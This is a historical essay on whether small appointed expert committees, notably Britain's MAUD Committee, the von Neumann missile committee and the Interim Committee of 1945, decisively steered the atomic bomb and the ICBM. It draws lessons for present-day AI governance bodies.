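# Have small appointed expert bodies ever decisively steered a transformative technology?

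## How to tell whether a committee steered a technology

Governments and companies often appoint a small group of experts to advise on or oversee a powerful new technology. The US government did so for the atomic bomb in the 1940s, and the US National Academy of Sciences did so in the 1970s for recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. Governments and companies are now doing it for artificial intelligence. It is harder than it looks to tell whether any such group has ever decisively changed what happened, or whether these groups mostly approve what was going to happen anyway, because the minutes and the officials' thanks can be the same in both cases.

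On 2 October 2026 the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, announced a thirteen-member National Council on Artificial Intelligence. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI first met in March 2026. A team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, now has employee-like access to one of the leading AI companies, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

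People who promote such arrangements often cite historical precedents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), cites banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside bank employees. Tony Oweke, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, points to climate change and biodiversity as fields where scientific assessment can help bring about collective action if it keeps its credibility and political backing. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, recalls that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, as a precedent before the US Senate in May 2023. If the precedents are weak, the new bodies may give the public unwarranted reassurance.

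### Steering and ratifying

An *appointed expert body* is a group, usually of five to forty people, whose members are chosen for their knowledge by an authority rather than by voters. The *appointing authority* is the official, government or company that creates the body, chooses its members and can usually dissolve it. Canada's council fits this definition. The "Super Intelligence Force" that President Trump announced two days later has a similar subject but does not fit, because it coordinates the government's own officials. According to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026), its members include the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and they report to Trump and the White House chief of staff.

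A *transformative technology* changes the course of economies, wars or societies, not just of one industry. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) expected AI to become one and compared it with nuclear weapons, which reshaped geopolitics, and with the industrial revolution.

The *default course* is what would probably have happened if the body had never met. *Steering* means moving events off the default course in a way that lasts. *Ratifying* means approving a course that somebody has already chosen or that is already under way, which lends it authority. Ratifying can be useful to a politician who wants protection from criticism, and it can overlap with steering. If a plan would have collapsed without the experts' approval, collapse was the default course, so their approval counts as steering.

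Four questions separate the two in practice. A body steered a technology only if the answer to all four is yes.

1. Was the matter still open when the body met? The best evidence is whatever has a date on it from before the first meeting: budgets, contracts, draft orders, letters.
2. Did the body depart from the default course? Agreement with the existing plan, however carefully the members reasoned their way to it, does not count.
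3. Was it followed? Someone with the power to act has to have acted on the recommendation, and because of it.
4. Did the effect last? A fair test is whether the change survived the departure of the people who first accepted it. For an act that nobody can undo, such as dropping a bomb, this question answers itself.

A government can follow all of a committee's advice without being steered by it. Suppose a transport ministry decides in January to let delivery drones fly over cities. By March it has a budget, a signed contract for radio beacons and draft rules that keep the drones below 120 metres. In April it appoints nine engineers to advise on whether to go ahead. In September they recommend going ahead, with a ceiling of 120 metres. The minister accepts all their recommendations, but the drones fly exactly as they would have without the committee.

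The case is different if the engineers also recommend a ban on night flights, which no draft had contained, and the minister accepts it. If the next minister drops the ban a year later, the engineers changed the plan, but only briefly. If the ban is still in place after ten years and three ministers, they steered something small. In both cases, the judgment depends on what happened to the ban, not on how many other recommendations the minister accepted.

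It can also be hard to tell from official papers whether the experts had any influence. In this example, the ministry may have written 120 metres into its draft because it knew which engineers it would have to satisfy, so the experts had influence before they met. Or it may have picked those nine because they had already called 120 metres safe, in which case they had none. The official papers would look the same either way. Only private letters or candid recollections could show which happened, and often neither exists.

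### Advice, veto, decision and the list of options

Expert bodies also differ in what they can do when someone disagrees with them. Most have only *advisory power*, meaning they can make recommendations that others may ignore. Canada's council is advisory. Under the terms in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ministers and departments "will remain accountable for policy decisions and implementation".

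A veto is the power to block a course without the power to choose what happens instead. The history of the lie detector, as told by Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser in *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* (Issues in Science and Technology), illustrates how much a veto adds to expert advice. After the 1922 murder trial of James Frye, a US federal court held that scientific evidence was admissible only if it came from methods that the scientific community generally accepted. The polygraph failed that test, so scientists' doubts worked as something close to a veto in court, and a 2003 report from the National Academies did much to keep the machine out. Employers, unlike judges, did not have to act on the same doubts. In 1983 the Office of Technology Assessment, an expert agency of the US Congress, found "limited scientific evidence" that polygraph testing was valid, but it also estimated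 that Americans outside the federal government took more than a million polygraph tests a year for hiring purposes.

*Delegated power* goes further. It is the legal power to make decisions without the appointing authority approving each one. Central bank committees that set interest rates are the standard example. Delegated power is much stronger with *removal protection*, a rule that lets the authority dismiss members only for stated causes such as misconduct. Without that rule, an authority that dislikes a decision can replace the people who made it.

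The differences matter for the banking precedent. David Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank regulators have an effect only because serious government penalties back them. METR can inspect and publish what it finds. Amodei also wants governments to require other leading companies to admit evaluators, but that requirement would not penalize companies for what the evaluators find. Karpf seems right that the precedent is a body backed by penalties, while the proposal so far is mostly for one that can inspect and publish.

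The hardest kind of influence to see is setting the options that others choose from. An official who chooses freely among three courses keeps all formal power, yet whoever left out a fourth may have decided the outcome. Expert bodies can gain or lose influence this way. A panel asked how to do something has little room to advise against doing it, and much of the argument over the Interim Committee, which advised on the use of the atomic bomb in 1945, concerns which alternatives its members seriously considered. In Canada, Carney will "play an active role" in setting the new council's agenda, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Prime Minister Mark Carney to take 'active role'* (2026). That may make him listen to the council more closely, but it also leaves much of the choice of subjects with the person it advises.

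### Two years sooner, or never

"Changed the course of a technology" can mean that the technology arrived earlier or later, or that it never arrived. Preventing a technology has a much larger effect than shifting its date. If a technology does a fixed amount of good or harm each year once it exists, bringing it forward by two years adds two years' worth, while preventing it permanently removes every year's worth from then on.

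A difference of two years can sometimes be decisive. An atomic bomb first ready in 1947 would very probably have come too late for the Second World War. Amodei makes a similar argument for "pacing" AI, which means slowing its development without halting it. Amodei claims that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spend the time making the models safe. Amodei thinks the same delay would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Securing a delay is therefore only part of a committee's task, because the value of the delay depends on how people use it.

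It also takes less agreement to speed up a technology than to stop it. A committee can speed one up by persuading a single rich government or company, and the technology can't be uninvented once it exists. Stopping it requires every capable party to hold back, year after year. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) describes how fragile that restraint can be. In 2015 scientists publicly called for a moratorium on making heritable changes to the DNA of human embryos. In 2018 a scientist in China announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. The experiment broke Chinese regulations, and the scientist went to prison for three years, but only after the babies were born.

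Attempts to slow a technology can backfire. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms that makes a bomb possible, and some journals began holding papers back. Aidinoff and Kaiser recount that Soviet physicists noticed fission papers had suddenly become scarce in an American journal. They took the scarcity as confirmation that a weapon was possible and pressed their government harder to take the matter seriously.

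There is also a large middle ground. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Vermeer counts ten countries that have ever built or acquired them, including South Africa, which gave them up. Nobody stopped the technology, but it spread far less than people in a good position to judge had expected.

### What comparisons between AI and history conclude

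A fair amount of writing already compares AI with older technologies. The broadest survey of the nuclear comparisons is Sophia Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), which reviews 43 works that draw explicitly on nuclear history to give advice about AI. It sorts them into four groups by the problem they address: the early development of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation.

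Critics of the analogy between nuclear weapons and AI usually say that the two technologies are too different. A nuclear weapon is a specific military device, while AI has uses everywhere. Uranium is easier to track than software, and private companies lead in AI, whereas states led in nuclear weapons. Hatz accepts most of this but replies that the comparison can be useful even if the likeness isn't close. It provides concepts such as deterrence, and it helps identify approaches that failed, or that worked for uranium but would not work for code. The sweeping plans of the 1940s for international control of atomic energy also make it respectable to discuss equally ambitious plans now.

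This is a good defence of reading nuclear history, but it does little to support citing a past body as proof that a new one will work. That argument holds only if the two cases are alike in the ways that mattered, and Hatz does not claim that they are.

Vermeer, at the research organisation RAND, compared AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and found no perfect match. The best fit depends on how AI develops. If it is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on physical equipment that inspectors can monitor, the nuclear model may suit it. If the risks are minimal, the Internet's looser governance may be enough. If it is dangerous and easy to obtain, genetic engineering is the closer case. Vermeer advises caution about copying the governance of encryption, where the US government and industry clashed over export limits and security suffered.

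Others dispute the choice of comparison. Lilian Coral, in *A Historical Model for AI Regulation and Collaboration*, calls the nuclear analogy counterproductive and prefers the Human Genome Project. Rebecca Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Röhrlich thinks history offers lessons but no blueprints. In the nuclear case, states adopted the controls they could agree on rather than the tightest ones available.

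Of these writers, Aidinoff and Kaiser come closest to the question of expert bodies. Scientists and engineers did not decide alone how society would use the technology in any of their three cases (early nuclear weapons, the biotechnology of the 1970s and the polygraph). Aidinoff and Kaiser regard even the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where biologists proposed rules for their own recombinant DNA research, as a small part of a much larger process. This is evidence against the idea that experts were in sole charge, but it leaves open whether a small group made the difference as one of several participants. None of Hatz's four groups covers that question either.

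### Two traps in the evidence

Vermeer acknowledges that the four technologies were chosen mainly because influential people were already proposing to borrow from them. That is a sensible way to choose if the aim is to inform a debate, but it means that the sample reflects what people like to cite. Famous committees are a skewed sample too, because people remember a committee that changed something, or one that was close to a great event that would have happened without it, and forget those whose reports were ignored. A committee that quietly prevented a disaster may be the most forgotten, because nothing happened to draw attention to it.

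So if four out of ten famous committees turn out to have steered a technology, that doesn't mean committees in general succeed 40 percent of the time. The bias toward famous cases matters less when asking whether a committee has ever steered a technology, because one solid case is enough to answer that. Famous cases can also show how a committee came to matter, which is probably more useful to know when designing a new one.

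The other trap is that nobody can observe the course a technology would have taken without the committee. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord's point that history offers no direct counterfactuals, and Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe's related worry that the early nuclear age happened only once and left a biased record. Committee members who write memoirs, for instance, may be biased about whether their committee mattered.

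A decent estimate is still possible from plans that predate the body and from what happened in countries that had no such body. The start of the nuclear age illustrates the second method. The first indication of fission came in December 1938. By April 1939, in Aidinoff and Kaiser's account, the German education ministry was banning uranium exports and holding a secret meeting on military uses, the Japanese government had launched a study of fission weapons, and several British physicists were urging their government to secure uranium ore from the Belgian Congo. Albert Einstein's letter warning President Roosevelt dates from that August, and a few weeks later the physicist Igor Kurchatov informed the Soviet government. With five countries alert to the idea in under a year, it is very hard to believe that nobody would have looked into a bomb without an expert body. Whether anybody would have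 built one by 1945 is a much harder question, because building a bomb takes factories, a far greater commitment than a study.

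## The MAUD Committee of 1941 and the von Neumann missile committee of 1954

By the end of 1939 scientists had warned several governments about uranium, but no government had started to build a bomb. In July 1941 a British committee of half a dozen physicists, code-named MAUD, reported that a bomb was practicable and could be ready in time for the war. In February 1954 eleven scientists and engineers under the mathematician John von Neumann reached a similar conclusion for the US Air Force about the intercontinental ballistic missile, a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead between continents. Both committees are credited with getting a weapon built sooner. MAUD deserves most of that credit and von Neumann's committee rather less, although von Neumann himself may deserve more.

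### A pound of uranium

In early 1940, physicists had a reasonable argument that a uranium bomb could not work. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. In natural uranium this chain reaction dies out, because 99.3 percent of the metal is uranium-238, an isotope that absorbs too many of the neutrons. Slowing the neutrons might help, but then each round of fissions would take about a ten-thousandth of a second. In that time the metal would heat up, burst its container and expand until the neutrons escaped, and the explosion would be no bigger than that of ordinary explosives.

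Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, found the gap in this argument. In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, they considered nearly pure uranium-235, the rare isotope that makes up the other 0.7 percent. They expected fast neutrons to split it at almost every collision, so the neutrons did not need slowing. The reaction would then grow about 25,000 times faster, quickly enough to release much of its energy before the metal flew apart.

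Their most important number was the critical mass, the amount of uranium-235 below which too many neutrons escape for the reaction to sustain itself. They assumed that each nucleus presents a target of 10⁻²³ square centimetres to a fast neutron. On that assumption, a neutron travels 2.6 centimetres on average before it hits a nucleus. The critical radius is 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 centimetres, and a ball of uranium with that radius weighs about 600 grams.

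This estimate was far too low. Nobody had measured the target size for fast neutrons, and the critical mass is very sensitive to it. If the target is half as big, the neutrons travel twice as far, the radius doubles and the mass goes up eightfold. American physicists who reviewed the question in November 1941 preferred a target less than a third as large, which gives about 22 kilograms in the memorandum's formula. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) finds the estimate badly off but the analysis fundamentally sound. That seems fair, since an aircraft can easily carry 22 kilograms of uranium.

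### What MAUD found

Henry Tizard, who chaired a government committee on the science of air defence, set up the MAUD Committee to act on the memorandum, according to the Wellcome Collection's *MAUD Committee*. Ptak (2008) lists the members as George Paget Thomson (chair), Mark Oliphant, Patrick Blackett, James Chadwick, Philip Moon and John Cockcroft, and dates their first meeting to 10 April 1940. Winston Churchill became prime minister a month later, although some accounts say he created the committee while in that office.

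The MAUD Committee had to find out how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, whether anyone could separate it in bulk, what the factory would cost and whether the bomb could be ready before the war ended. Separation was the hard part, because uranium-235 and uranium-238 behave almost identically in chemical reactions and differ in weight by little more than 1 percent. Frisch and Peierls had proposed thermal diffusion, in which the lighter isotope drifts towards the hot side of a tube of gas, and they thought 100,000 tubes might yield 100 grams a day. The committee preferred to force a uranium gas repeatedly through very fine gauzes, which the lighter molecules pass through slightly more easily.

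In its 1941 report on using uranium for a bomb, the MAUD Committee wrote that its members had started "with more skepticism than belief". They now thought that 25 pounds (about 11 kilograms) of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT. A plant costing about £5 million could make enough for three bombs a month, and Imperial Chemical Industries estimated that the material for the first could be ready by the end of 1943. The committee admitted that nobody could test the main principle on a small scale, because any amount below the critical mass is inert. It still recommended going ahead at the highest priority.

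Several of these numbers were wrong. No country had a bomb at the end of 1943, and the American project eventually cost about $2 billion, roughly a hundred times the price of MAUD's plant, though that paid for much more than one plant. The committee had also dismissed plutonium, which the United States used in one of its two wartime bombs. But it was right that a bomb could be built within a few years, and that was its most important claim.

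The Ministry of Aircraft Production issued the MAUD Committee's report in July 1941. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth's official American account from 1945, gives the date as 15 July. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The S-1 Committee* (2017) says March 1941, but if that were right, Washington would have ignored the report for half a year.

### Briggs and the Academy

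The Americans had started earlier. In the autumn of 1939, after the economist Alexander Sachs brought him Einstein's letter, President Roosevelt appointed an Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. On 1 November Briggs and two military colleagues reported that a bomb was a possibility, but very little followed. Smyth records that the Army and Navy gave $6,000 in February 1940, and that by November the project had spent about $3,200 on graphite and cadmium. A year later the government had approved sixteen uranium projects worth about $300,000, while the radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology alone had a budget of several million dollars.

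Briggs shares the blame for this with more powerful people who also had doubts. Vannevar Bush, who took charge of the government's military research in June 1940, and other members of his research committee worried that uranium would yield only a source of power, which would not help in the war. Briggs himself asked for an outside review in the spring of 1941. The National Academy of Sciences appointed a panel under the physicist Arthur Compton, which reported on 17 May and again on 11 July. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes Bush as disappointed by the July report. On 18 July Bush's committee approved another $267,000 and expected to need much more later.

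That is probably the best evidence of what would have happened otherwise. In the summer of 1941, American uranium research was growing slowly, and nobody in charge of it had a plan for a bomb.

### From London to Roosevelt

Within days of the Academy's July report, Bush and James Conant, the chemist who worked most closely with him, received a draft of the British report from the London liaison office. Bush therefore can't have first heard of MAUD through Oliphant, as a more colourful story has it, though the events in that story may well have happened. According to that story, Briggs had put the British papers in a safe without showing them to the rest of the uranium committee. Oliphant flew to Washington to find out why nobody had replied, discovered this, and took the matter to the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence, through whom it reached Bush.

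Oliphant's visit mattered more for its effect on Lawrence. In September Lawrence and Compton discussed uranium with Conant in Chicago. Conant had been urging Bush to have the project "put in wraps for the duration of the war", according to a quotation in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Moving Forward* (2014). He now said that, since Lawrence and Compton were offering plans for a definite weapon, the United States had to put everything into making it first.

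Thomson sent Conant the official MAUD report on 3 October. On 9 October Bush took the question to Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace. *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, from the US Energy Department's technical information office (OSTI), points out that he did not wait for a third Academy review that Compton was then preparing. Bush summarised the British findings and stressed how uncertain they were. Roosevelt agreed to a broader programme with a new organisation, money from a special source and a full exchange of information with Britain. In *Bush’s Letter to Roosevelt* the following March, Bush (1942) recalled the meeting and reported that he had expedited the work ever since, on the president's instructions.

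Compton's panel finished on 6 November. The National Academy of Sciences (1941) estimated that the critical mass was between 2 and 100 kilograms, that a separation plant would cost $50 million to $100 million, and that the work would take three or four years if the country made every possible effort. It expected each kilogram to do as much damage as 30 tons of TNT, about a fifth of what MAUD's figures imply. But the panel was unanimous that a bomb would work, and it suggested reorganising the programme.

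Bush forwarded the report to Roosevelt on 27 November. Officials told the uranium committee about the reorganisation just before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December. On 18 December the committee gave Lawrence $400,000 to continue working on one method of separation. This was more than the government had approved for all uranium research up to November. Roosevelt replied in writing on 19 January 1942, and by the spring money was no longer the constraint.

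### How many months

MAUD plainly helped, but there is a respectable case that the United States would have done the same without it. New measurements of uranium-235 had encouraged Compton and Lawrence, and Smyth gives these as a reason they proposed the third review. Lawrence was also interested in plutonium as another route to a bomb, which owed little to the British. Pearl Harbor then loosened military budgets, and the museum's account calls large-scale work after the attack "a foregone conclusion".

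If all of that had happened on the same schedule, Bush would have gone to Roosevelt in December instead of October, which would mean MAUD saved about two months.

This probably gives MAUD too little credit, because the third review resulted partly from its work. Bush wanted Compton to check the British results, and had the panel look specifically at critical mass and destructive power. The panel's appendix relies on a secret British paper for the efficiency of the explosion, and its main text disputes a British estimate of the damage. Smyth nevertheless calls the British and American reports independent evaluations, on the grounds that the panel never saw the MAUD report. Lawrence, who helped bring about the review, had heard a MAUD member argue for urgency.

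It's also unclear whether Pearl Harbor would have helped or hurt a project that still looked unlikely to succeed. War brings more money, but it also favours weapons that will be ready soon, and before September Conant thought uranium should wait until the war was over. Without MAUD, the doubters might have held out until Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago produced the first chain reaction in December 1942, fourteen months after Bush's meeting with Roosevelt.

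The MAUD Committee saved the atomic bomb project somewhere between two months and a little over a year. Six months is a reasonable guess, though no document establishes the figure. The committee warned that any considerable delay would set the weapon back by the same amount. That is roughly right if the project was waiting on the decision, but too pessimistic if the factories would have been late anyway. A six-month delay would have moved the first test from July 1945 to early 1946, by which time the war in the Pacific might have ended some other way.

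MAUD does well on the four questions. The matter was open, as the American budgets and Conant's doubts show. The committee departed from the default course by recommending a bomb at top priority when the American effort was drifting towards nuclear power. Roosevelt acted on its findings before any American panel had confirmed them, and nobody has been able to undo the result. The committee affected when the bomb was built rather than whether it was built, since too many physicists in too many countries were pursuing the idea for it to remain undeveloped. Although the British government appointed the committee, its greatest influence was on the American government.

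### A lighter warhead and a worse aim

The Atlas missile already existed as a design when von Neumann's committee met. In January 1951 the Air Force hired the aircraft maker Convair to study a rocket that could carry an 8,000-pound atomic warhead 5,000 nautical miles and land it within 1,500 feet of the target, according to the official history by Neufeld (1990). General Bernard Schriever, who later ran the programme, testified that such a missile would have weighed a million pounds and needed seven engines. No guidance system of the time was accurate enough for it.

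The hydrogen bomb, in which a fission explosion sets off the fusion of hydrogen, changed both requirements. The first one, tested on 1 November 1952, weighed 82 tons, far too heavy for a missile. But in March 1953 von Neumann and the physicist Edward Teller told the Air Force's scientific advisers that by 1960 a bomb weighing less than a ton could explode with the force of a million tons of TNT. According to Gainor (2011), *United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile*, that was fifty times the power of the fission warhead first planned for Atlas. Schriever was in the audience and went to Princeton in May to confirm the forecast with von Neumann. Trevor Gardner, the Air Force secretary's new assistant for research and development, made the same trip twelve days later.

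In October Gardner set up the Strategic Missiles Evaluation Committee, chaired by von Neumann and better known by its code name, the Tea Pot Committee. It reviewed Atlas alongside Snark and Navaho, two winged missiles the Air Force was also developing. Its report of 10 February 1954 concluded that a warhead might weigh only 1,500 pounds and that a miss of two or three nautical miles would be acceptable. A lighter warhead needs a smaller rocket, and the Atlas that eventually flew had three engines and weighed a quarter of a million pounds.

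The hydrogen bomb can't account for all of the change in the accuracy requirement, which the committee relaxed by a factor of eight to twelve. A bigger explosion allows a bigger miss, but the distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows only with the cube root of its power, so fifty times the power gives about 3.7 times the distance. Probably the old requirement had been stricter than a missile aimed at cities ever needed, and it had survived because nobody with enough standing had challenged it.

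The committee also wanted to take overall direction of the project away from Convair. It proposed a "radical reorganization" under a new management agency, which could draw up a fresh programme within a year and have missiles ready for use in six to eight years. The committee would have kept Snark in a simpler form and continued Navaho mainly for its rocket engine.

Gardner turned this into a plan costing $1.5 billion over five years. The Air Force's top commanders endorsed it in March, partly because they feared losing long-range missiles to the Army. On 19 March 1954, thirty-seven days after the report, Air Force Secretary Harold Talbott ordered the service to go ahead. The Air Force gave Atlas its highest development priority on 14 May, and Schriever's new missile division began work in California on 1 July. Atlas first flew in June 1957 and entered service in 1959.

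### Did Gardner pick the answer?

The obvious objection is that Gardner knew what the committee would find. He had publicly called for a faster ballistic missile programme before the committee existed. According to the summary in Matthews (2010), *A Fiery Peace in a Cold War, by Neil Sheehan, pp. 207-228*, the idea of appointing one came from Simon Ramo, an engineer who suggested that a group of top scientists could assure "the brass" that the missile was feasible. The Air Staff, the Air Force's headquarters, wanted its own Scientific Advisory Board to do the review, but Gardner got an independent committee instead. He later recalled choosing members who he hoped would influence sceptics in the Air Force and elsewhere in government.

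Some of the appointments look bad even by the standards of the time. Ramo and his business partner, Dean Wooldridge, sat on the committee while their new company was under contract to give the committee technical support. After the committee recommended a new management arrangement, the Air Force hired the same company to help manage the missile programme. The aircraft industry, which had obvious interests of its own, complained bitterly. The Air Force did bar the company from building missile hardware without special permission.

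Gardner knew exactly what von Neumann thought. Von Neumann had been telling the Air Force about light hydrogen warheads since March, and in October a panel he chaired for the Scientific Advisory Board had called for looser accuracy requirements. On the central technical question, the Tea Pot Committee repeated what von Neumann had already concluded.

None of this makes the committee's answer wrong, and people Gardner had not chosen also reached it. In November 1953 Bruno Augenstein, a physicist at RAND, the Air Force's research contractor, finished a study in which he also cut the warhead to 1,500 pounds and foresaw no technical obstacle to the missile. He expected it to be operational before 1960, five years sooner than the existing plan. The two studies were not fully independent, because Augenstein briefed the committee in December. But the results of the hydrogen bomb tests that began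 on 1 March 1954 did not depend on Gardner, and the first bomb tested was almost three times as powerful as its designers had predicted.

The committee also overruled its chairman, von Neumann, on what to say about Soviet missiles. His first draft used strong language, but the evidence was thin, and the other members insisted on saying only that a Soviet lead could not be ruled out. He had to put his "grave concern" in a personal note instead.

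A better objection is that von Neumann's committee wasn't needed. The Soviet leadership, whose missile plans American officials knew almost nothing about, approved an intercontinental missile, the R-7, on 20 May 1954. Gainor describes no comparable outside panel there. The prospect of a hydrogen warhead seems to have been enough to persuade the leadership. The physicist Andrei Sakharov overestimated the warhead's weight at five or six tons, so Soviet engineers designed a bigger rocket.

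Historians disagree about what had held Atlas back. Edmund Beard blamed resistance inside the Air Force and credited the changes the Eisenhower administration made in 1953. Gainor thinks the missile made little military sense before light hydrogen bombs, and that Atlas could have begun in the mid-1950s without the new administration but not without the new bomb. Bair, an Air Force officer who studied the programme, finds no single breakthrough or leader behind it, though he agrees that the first push came from outside military channels. The committee mattered a great deal if Beard is right, because it was a tool for overcoming resistance, but if Gainor is right, the hydrogen bomb would have led to some version of the same programme before long.

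Gainor has the stronger argument about the bomb, but people still had to decide to act on the new technical possibility. The Air Staff had resisted speeding up Atlas in 1951 and 1952. Donald Quarles, the assistant defense secretary for research, had read a draft of the committee's findings and agreed on 2 February that carrying them out would be "tough going". After the decision was made, General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the bomber force, still expected Atlas to fail. Without the committee, RAND's study and the March tests would have reached an organisation with many reasons to wait, so the committee may have saved a year or so.

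By the four questions, the von Neumann committee is a weaker case than MAUD. The Air Staff was still undecided, but Gardner had largely made up his mind. The recommendation departed from the existing plan, though it was close to what RAND was about to propose anyway. The Air Force followed it quickly, and the effect lasted. Quarles, who succeeded Talbott as Air Force secretary, pressed for a cheaper programme, but Atlas still had its high priority in the summer of 1957, when the rival Titan missile lost some of its own. The committee probably changed the date of the American missile by a modest amount. Von Neumann's visitors in the spring of 1953 may have had more effect than his committee did the following winter.

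### Why a finding could move them

Most of the people these committees persuaded already wanted the weapon, if it could be built. Bush and Conant doubted that uranium would provide a bomb that would help win the war. Many Air Force officers had a similar doubt about Atlas, which they expected to take another decade. New facts can remove doubts like these, and the doubters can change sides without giving up any principle. Conant did so within a single conversation. LeMay, whose attachment to bombers rested on more than a forecast, was harder to persuade.

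The findings also came in a form that officials could use. MAUD described a weapon that an existing bomber could carry, estimated its cost, and expected it to be ready while Britain might still be at war. Officials did not have to approve the whole cost at once. MAUD expected no very large spending until engineers had tested a model of the separation plant, and the Academy's panel asked for "some millions of dollars" to begin with. Fear of a rival helped both MAUD and the von Neumann committee, although the evidence about German and Soviet progress was poor.

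Frisch and Peierls warned in 1940 that the bomb would probably kill large numbers of civilians, and that this might make it "unsuitable as a weapon for use by this country". The general part of the MAUD report covers the mass, the cost, the factory and the date, but does not mention that doubt.

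## The Interim Committee and the use of the atomic bomb in 1945

In May 1945, about two months before the first test of the American bomb, the doubt about killing civilians reached people who could act on it. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had just set up the eight-member Interim Committee. On 1 June it recommended that the United States drop the bomb on Japan as soon as possible, without warning, on a war plant surrounded by houses. An American bomber destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August.

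The Interim Committee had limited influence on how the bomb was used. Engineers and officers had settled most of the plan before the committee discussed it. Stimson himself made the one lasting change to the target list, the removal of Kyoto.

### A committee for the postwar years

Stimson chaired the committee, and George Harrison, a life insurance executive who advised him on the bomb, took over when he was away. Stimson (1947), in *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*, names the other members as Vannevar Bush, James Conant, the physicist Karl Compton, Ralph Bard of the Navy Department, William Clayton of the State Department, and James Byrnes, who represented President Truman and became secretary of state that July. A Scientific Panel of four physicists advised the committee: Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence, Karl Compton's brother Arthur, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos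 laboratory, where scientists were designing the bomb. Bush, Conant and the whole panel had spent years trying to make the bomb work.

The Interim Committee's formal job was mostly postwar planning, rather than advice on using the bomb. Its mandate, which the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014) reproduces, covered "temporary war controls and later publicity", postwar research, development and controls, and the laws these would need. The Department of Energy's *Debate over How to Use the Bomb* also includes the proper wartime use of the weapon in the committee's original task. But a memorandum Stimson took to Truman on 25 April fits the narrower version. He proposed a committee that would recommend government action once secrecy ended, and would help the War Department prepare for postwar problems in the meantime.

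General Leslie Groves, who ran the Army's bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, later said the committee's purpose was not so much to give advice as to show Americans and foreign leaders that the War Department had not decided alone. The public would see a decision by "individuals well removed from the immediate influence of men in uniform". Groves had some reason to belittle a committee of civilians. But when critics attacked the bombings after the war, Stimson did cite the committee as evidence that he had sought the best advice available.

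The Truman Library's *The Decision to Drop the Atomic Bomb* lists notes from eight Interim Committee meetings between 9 May and 19 July. The committee dealt with the use of the bomb mainly at three of them, on 31 May, 1 June and 21 June.

### A bomb built for cities

By then the bomb was already much better suited to destroying light buildings, of the sort that filled Japanese cities, than to other targets. Malloy (2009), in *Four Days in May*, traces this to Los Alamos, where from 1944 engineers worked on a weapon whose blast would flatten such buildings. In December 1944 William Parsons, the head of the laboratory's ordnance division, thought the choice of which Japanese city to destroy first would depend mainly on the strength of the buildings and the shape of the ground.

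Military preparations were also well advanced. A B-29 squadron was training for the mission by the end of 1944, according to a study in Foreign Affairs (1957). The Pacific island of Tinian was chosen as its base in late February 1945, according to Burr's *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (2005).

In April Groves set up a Target Committee of Air Force officers and project scientists, including John von Neumann. At their first meeting, on 27 April, they decided to look for urban areas at least three miles across. On 10 and 11 May, in Oppenheimer's office, they ruled out small military targets unless they lay within a much larger area the blast could damage. They gave Kyoto and Hiroshima the highest priority. They had already given Tokyo a lower priority because earlier raids had burned so much of it that little was left for a new bomb to destroy.

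This reasoning was narrow but consistent. Once the members had made blast damage their aim and allowed for inaccurate bombing, they were bound to choose the city centre. A factory on the edge of a town is a poor target for a blast weapon, because much of the blast spreads over open country and a bomb that lands a mile or two wide may hit nothing. A bomb aimed at the middle of a large city destroys a great deal even if it misses badly.

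On 28 May the Target Committee, whose list was now Kyoto, Hiroshima and Niigata, left the exact aiming points to be settled at the base. It agreed "to neglect location of industrial areas as pin point target" and to try to put the first bomb in the centre of whichever city was attacked. The biggest war plants in all three cities stood on the outskirts, so the plan, as Malloy points out, virtually guaranteed that they would escape serious damage.

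### From a naval base to a war plant

Stimson and General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, did not know about these recommendations when they discussed the bomb on 29 May, and their own ideas were quite different. Stimson had told Truman on 16 May that the rule of sparing civilians should apply, as far as possible, to any new weapon. Marshall now suggested hitting a purely military target first, such as a large naval base. If that failed, the United States could name several manufacturing areas, warn the people there to leave, and then destroy one.

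The next morning Stimson sent for Groves and asked to see the Target Committee's report. Groves said he would rather show it to Marshall first. Stimson answered, as Groves remembered it, that this time he was going to be "the final deciding authority", and had the report fetched. Later that day Groves told the Air Force that Stimson and Marshall, the two most senior people in the War Department, had not approved the three targets, "particularly Kyoto". The targeting plan was therefore in doubt on the eve of the Interim Committee's main meeting.

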